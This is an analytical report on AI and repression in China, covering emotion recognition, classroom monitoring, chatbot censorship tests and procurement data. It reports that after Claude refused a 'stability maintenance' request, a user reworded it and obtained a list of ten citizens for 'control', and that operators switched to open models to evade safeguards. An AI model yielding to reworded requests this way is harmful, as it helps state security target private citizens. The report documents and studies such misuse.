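Article 19's evidence is strongest on what companies advertised. Lenovo offered schools "smart education solutions" that included speech, gesture and facial emotion recognition. It had sold education technology in at least a dozen provinces, including Sichuan and Tibet. But emotion recognition was a separate module, so the sales do not show how many schools had or used it. Ahmed and Marda acknowledged this, as did the Taipei Times (2021) in its report on their findings. Lenovo did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

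At a Beijing police equipment fair in 2019, Taigusys representatives said the company's prison system could prevent violence and self-harm by alerting staff to inmates with "abnormal emotions". The Guardian later interviewed the company's founder, Chen Wei, and reported that Taigusys had systems in about 300 prisons and other detention facilities, connecting 60,000 cameras (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2021). The article does not name the facilities or cite any contracts, so the figures seem to be the company's own. They also do not show how many of the cameras analyse emotions.

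For other companies, too, the evidence gets thinner between the advertisement and the actual use:

| Company | What it advertised | Reported sales or trials | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinktech | Interrogation software that detects eight emotions | Sales to police and prosecutors in seven regions | A police pilot in one district of Wuhan |
| Alpha Hawkeye | Early warning of threats at stations and airports | Trials in Beijing, Urumqi and other cities, some perhaps with facial recognition only | A local news story about 153 people caught at one railway station |
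| Hanwang Education | Weekly behaviour scores for pupils | At least seven schools by December 2017 | A manager opened a teacher's account at one school for a journalist |
| Hikvision | Classroom software that detects seven emotions | A trial at Hangzhou No. 11, in two classes according to the school | Students and teachers described their experiences |

This is good evidence that some police forces and schools tried the technology, but it gives no reliable idea of how many.

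### How can an inaccurate system do harm?

People may change their behaviour because they believe a camera is assessing them, accurately or not, as some students in Hangzhou did. One said that after the cameras arrived, "I haven't dared to be absent-minded in class." Some students found that staring straight ahead was enough for the system to rate them as attentive. Others stopped taking the scores seriously when they saw attentive classmates getting a C. One teacher said they had never criticised anyone for appearing on the screen. At a school in Inner Mongolia, students unplugged Hanwang's cameras the day before their final exams.

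Chen Wei also said that constant monitoring made prisoners more docile, but he was selling the system. The evidence that people guard their expressions consists of a few interviews, mostly about looking attentive in class, and does not show that anyone hid a political opinion.

Officials may also use an alert as a pretext to stop someone they already distrust. The clearest evidence comes from a US airport screening programme in which officers learned to look for suspicious expressions without software. Some told the New York Times that they simply pulled aside people whose looks they disliked.

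During Alpha Hawkeye's trial at Yiwu railway station, the authorities caught 153 alleged criminals in a year. The local news headline focused on people carrying two different ID cards, whom officers might have caught with an ordinary document check. Ahmed and Marda do not report how many innocent travellers the police stopped. In an academic paper, two researchers at Sichuan Police College proposed using emotion recognition at the Tibetan border to find "Tibetan independence elements", which shows how the technology could serve as a pretext for political policing.

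### Developments since 2021

In spring 2019, Hangzhou No. 11 said it had stopped assessing facial expressions but would still detect heads on desks. Several Chinese universities now use AI to measure posture in a similar way. In November 2026, a screenshot linked to Nanjing University's "smart classroom" system spread online. According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), it showed that 95 of 159 expected students had turned up and that the "heads-up rate" was 92.63 percent (88 of the 95).

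The Chinese news site The Paper (2026) reported that the university's 31.5 million yuan project covered 113 classrooms, and that the tender called for a system that could recognise faces and calculate the heads-up rate. The university replied that the screenshot came from online teaching supervision at its Suzhou campus in May. It said the system did not recognise faces without authorisation, attendance did not affect grades, and the system no longer counted raised heads.

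Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) reported that several other universities also record heads-up rates with AI. China Newsweek (2026) named Jiangnan University and Shenyang Institute of Technology among those with AI systems for monitoring classes, and found that many students felt watched. These systems are not presented as detecting joy or fear, but they rely on a similarly doubtful inference from a person's outward behavior to their mental state. The blogger Ye Kefei, whose criticism China Digital Times translated, pointed out that a student looking down may be reading the textbook, while one looking up may be daydreaming.

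Police suppliers are still advertising more ambitious products. Zhang (2026) reported in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that companies at a Beijing trade fair in June 2026 said their equipment could help police assess suspects' mental state and risk level. Tiandy, a surveillance company, showed a camera that it says can measure the heart rate and blood pressure of six people in about ten seconds, with more than 90 percent accuracy. It recommended the camera for areas where people wait for interrogation. Tiandy said the technology could also catch police breaking the rules, for example by questioning a suspect with only one officer present. A fair in Jiangsu province that September featured AI lie detection, according to Tay (2026) in *How to catch a baddie*.

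Academic work on emotion recognition also continues. In *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom*, Jie and Li (2026) report an experimental accuracy of 93.3 percent for software that estimates students' emotions from images, sound and text.

This suggests continuing demand and development, but there is little evidence here that Chinese police or schools widely use emotion recognition in the strict sense. Prisons are especially hard for outsiders to check, and the evidence from the trade fairs neither confirms nor refutes Taigusys's figures.

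Chinese law offers limited protection. The Personal Information Protection Law was still a draft when Ahmed and Marda were writing, and took effect in November 2021. It treats biometric data as sensitive, but permits cameras in public places where public security requires them. Rules in force since June 2025 restrict facial recognition, which they define as identifying people by their faces. Software that labels someone's mood without identifying them therefore appears to fall outside these rules.

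The European Union has come closer to what Article 19 wanted. Since February 2, 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover police use of emotion recognition, which the Act classes as high-risk and subjects to additional requirements. An interrogation product like CM Cross's could still be legal in Europe if it met those requirements.

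## Has AI made repression in China more effective?

In 2023, Freedom House suggested that chatbots could become a tool of censorship, but it could cite only a handful of cases in which they had refused to answer. Researchers have since put hundreds of political questions to Chinese models, and in September 2026 an American AI company reported that Chinese police and intelligence offices were using its chatbot in their daily work. The claim that China uses AI for censorship and surveillance now has much firmer support than when the three rights groups published their best-known reports. There is less evidence that AI has made repression more effective, and the best of it concerns facial recognition.

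### Chinese chatbots on political questions

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, sent 64 controversial but lawful requests to each of eight models in August and September 2025. In 24 of them they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40 for a Facebook post promoting one. The topics ranged from transgender athletes to the status of Taiwan, and all the prompts were in English. These are the shares of requests that each model fulfilled:

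| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, China) | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (China) | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (US) | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (US) | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (US) | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| Llama 4 (US) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (France) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Grok 4 (US) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

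The total scores are a poor measure of Chinese censorship. DeepSeek tied with GPT-5 and beat Claude because many of the topics had nothing to do with China and some American models often declined to write posts. The requests for arguments provide better evidence. Only the Chinese models refused any of these (Qwen refused six and DeepSeek five), and all the refusals were on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs or Xi Jinping's consolidation of power. The researchers ran Qwen on Google's cloud, so its refusals probably came from the model itself rather than a filter on Alibaba's website. However, they sent each prompt only once, and a model may answer differently the next time.

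Pan and Xu ran a test better suited to the question in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They collected 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They put each question to nine models 100 times, testing some models in 2023 and others in 2025. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

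About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. People can at least infer from a refusal that a subject is off limits, but someone who had never heard of Liu might believe the false description.

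Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove Chinese regulation caused the difference between Chinese and foreign models. But that gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which it should not have if the Chinese models were simply worse. The gap was also much larger than the difference between any one model's answers in Chinese and in English, so Chinese-language training data cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the government's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023.

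Counting refusals misses subtler forms of control. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, tested models from ten companies, including some that foreign developers had built on Chinese models. It found none completely free of "information guidance", the party's practice of steering opinion by selecting what people hear. Even versions of DeepSeek that developers had altered to prevent refusals kept the official slant. The study was qualitative, so it gives no rate to compare with the others.

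The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, extended the testing to pictures. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) used 200 images likely to trigger censorship and found controls at several layers of the Chinese systems. ASPI also said in the report that the government was deploying AI throughout criminal justice, from policing to the courts. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article in ASPI's magazine The Strategist, went further and used the word "supercharge" to describe what generative AI does for the party-state. The image and text tests show a working system of censorship, but they cannot support that claim because none of these researchers measured what users came to believe or whether they looked elsewhere for information.

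### How Chinese security offices used Claude

Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, can see how people use its product. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it described four Chinese surveillance operations among those it had disrupted between January and July of that year:

| Targets | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | What they used Claude for |
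|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs in Syria, including members of armed units | A contractor for state security (low confidence) | Profiling people in chat groups and recruiting informants |
| Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | An intelligence office aligned with the government | Compiling dossiers, including material that could give officials leverage |
| Petitioners and activists in China, and dissidents abroad | A city cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau | Monitoring online opinion, choosing people to control and writing daily briefings |
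| Dissidents, minorities and foreign media | A contractor with government clients (medium confidence) | Scoring news and posts by political sensitivity and writing briefings for officials |

The second operation offers the most direct evidence for the claim about scale. According to Anthropic, a religious affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Anthropic does not give the old teams' size, output or cost, so the savings cannot be calculated. Some of the investigations may have been little more than completed templates.

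The contractor monitoring public opinion processed between 15 and a little over 30 foreign articles a day. One person could read that many, so the gain from AI was probably in translating and formatting them. The user in the Syrian operation knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing.

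Claude refused some requests, including several for covert interrogation. It also refused at first to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest. The user then reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting their petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning or watching their movements.

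So these offices had working systems for gathering information and writing reports, but the evidence shows only that they attempted the later steps. Anthropic does not report whether police questioned any of the ten people, or whether anyone in Syria agreed to inform. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. His claim is about the scale of surveillance and does not establish that repression has become more effective.

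Outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's account, because they cannot see the conversations behind it. The company also picked its most notable cases, which makes them a poor sample for estimating how common such use is. Chinese agencies can use domestic models, which Anthropic cannot monitor, and Klein said that some surveillance operators had switched to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. But OpenAI has also reported something similar. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes the company's earlier disclosure that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

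### What the police bought

The largest recent collection of procurement records comes from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats. Its report *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) maps purchases of digital surveillance equipment in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The police were the main buyers, and they acquired AI-enabled biometric technology, which identifies people by features such as their faces. They relied largely on domestic distributors, especially China's three biggest telecommunications companies. Hikvision, which developed the classroom cameras in Hangzhou, remained a major manufacturer of the equipment despite American sanctions.

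Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report more than 300,000 records. Nearly 166,000 of them came from Inner Mongolia and about 112,000 from Xinjiang's regional government. Inner Mongolia's records go back to December 2013, while Xinjiang's begin in September 2020, so the larger number does not mean that Inner Mongolia is under closer surveillance.

A Hong Kong subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for palm print and fingerprint systems. Police forces used computers to match fingerprints long before modern machine learning, so even a contract for biometric equipment may be weak evidence of AI use.

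All of this evidence is hard for Beijing to dismiss because it comes from the government's own records, but it shows only what was purchased, not whether it worked. Hong Kong's "AI City Brain", which would combine data from across the government, is at an even earlier stage. The city's leader announced the plan in September 2026, and a senior official later said the system was not meant for surveillance of individuals.

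### Did facial recognition reduce protests?

To test whether AI has made repression more effective, researchers have to link government purchases of the technology to what happened afterwards. Four economists did this for facial recognition in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). They used nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, according to ScienceBlog. The incidents came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports.

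They first found that local unrest led police and other authorities to buy more facial recognition, which makes it hard to judge whether the technology works. Places with many protests buy many cameras, so comparing places could make it look as if cameras cause protests. Comparing the same place before and after a purchase could make the cameras look more effective than they are, since protests often die down by themselves.

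Beraja and colleagues got round this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is not affected by police purchases. They compared prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition with prefectures that had bought little, allowing for differences in local wealth. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in the prefectures with more of the technology. Martin Beraja told MIT News, his university's news office, that the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest".

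This is the best available evidence that AI has made repression more effective. The result is a difference in how strongly the weather affects unrest, which does not translate easily into a number of protests prevented. Prefectures that bought more facial recognition may also have had more officers, more ordinary cameras or stricter local leaders, and the weather comparison alone can't separate the effects of these from the effect of facial recognition. If local censors also became stricter at the same time, fewer protests would have reached the news, and GDELT would have recorded a larger decline in unrest than actually occurred.

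The study is also of little use for judging generative AI, because its data end two years before ChatGPT appeared. Facial recognition could deter protesters who fear that police will identify them in a crowd. A chatbot that summarises foreign news for officials would have to work in some other way, so its effect may not be similar. The white paper protests of November 2022 also took place after years of camera purchases. They don't refute the study, which found only a reduction in unrest, but they show that these systems were far from preventing mass protest.

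### Officers, informants and exaggerated claims

The political scientist Minxin Pei offers the main alternative explanation of why surveillance works in China. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), he argues that it depends mostly on the Communist Party's organisation. Party committees coordinate the police, the secret services and other bodies. The police keep lists of people to watch and receive reports from informants in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods, who by Pei's estimate make up roughly 1 percent of the population. Technology helps, but other dictatorships could buy the same cameras and still lack the people to use them.

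History largely supports Pei's argument. The party built much of this organisation, and kept power for decades, before facial recognition was available. The police platform in Xinjiang also fits his account, because it ran on simple rules and needed an enormous number of officials to visit the people it flagged. His argument also suggests another reading of *AI-tocracy*, since a prefecture that buys many cameras after a protest is probably also recruiting informants and sending officers to people's homes.

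Other researchers doubt that the technology works as well as its promoters claim. ChinaFile examined 76,375 procurement notices from 2004 to 2020 and concluded that China did not have the seamless dragnet some observers had imagined. No single database held all the surveillance data. Officials around the country knew this and were trying to fix it, so the finding may be out of date.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do, as many sellers of emotion recognition did, and officials want to impress their superiors. Critics abroad can end up repeating their claims. The exaggeration may even help the police, since people who believe that cameras recognise everyone may stay away from protests whether or not the cameras can. Some of the effect reported in *AI-tocracy* could come from this belief, which would make it an effect of the technology but not of its accuracy.

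AI could still be contributing a great deal. Pei's argument is about what the system depends on, and software can increase an organisation's output without replacing it. The religious affairs office in Anthropic's account, for example, already had targets, templates and superiors who wanted reports, and AI apparently let far fewer people produce those reports. A state with a strong security bureaucracy might therefore gain more from the same chatbot than a state without one.

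How much AI helps an organisation depends on what limited it beforehand. If it had too few people to read posts and write dossiers, AI could help a great deal. But officials in Xinjiang already had more alerts than they could check properly, so thousands more dossiers would not help them unless they used the time saved on analysis for home visits and interrogations. Anthropic's evidence covers the writing of the dossiers but does not show what happened next.

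### Could AI weaken the government's control?

AI could also work against the authorities by giving people information that censors have removed. In Pan and Xu's test, GPT-4o refused none of the questions about Chinese politics, even when they were asked in Chinese. Someone in China who uses the model through a VPN can ask about Liu Xiaobo in their own language and probably get a useful answer, without knowing which foreign website to look for.

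The government seems to take this possibility seriously. In a chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, the legal scholar Ge Chen describes a de facto ban on most foreign models. If a Chinese model produces illegal content, its provider has to stop it, report it to the authorities and retrain the model. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) calls compliance with these standards a "unique and complex challenge" for companies.

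Generative AI also gives censors more to remove. Human Rights in China cites an official announcement from September 2026 that a campaign against AI-generated content had deleted more than 5.61 million items. The government's campaigns also cover fraud and impersonation, so most of these items may have been unrelated to dissent.

Foreign chatbots don't simply undo Chinese censorship, either. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* that found signs of Chinese state-coordinated media in the training of Western models. Several versions of Claude and GPT could reproduce distinctive phrases from that media at rates between 3 and nearly 10 percent. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, warned in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that products built on many major models could be spreading some governments' restrictions on political criticism without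 their developers intending it.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI might also mislead the authorities. Where people hide their opinions, software learns from distorted data and may then confirm what the rulers already believe. A leader who relies on it could miss growing discontent until protests break out.

There is a hint of this in Anthropic's cases. The contractor who monitored public opinion told Claude to write as an analyst serving the Chinese government and to put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations". The users who compiled dossiers on religious figures told it to adopt "China's standpoint". Officials who read the results would therefore have seen foreign criticism already labelled hostile. But human analysts in the same offices would probably have followed the same conventions, so it is unclear whether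 AI left their superiors worse informed.
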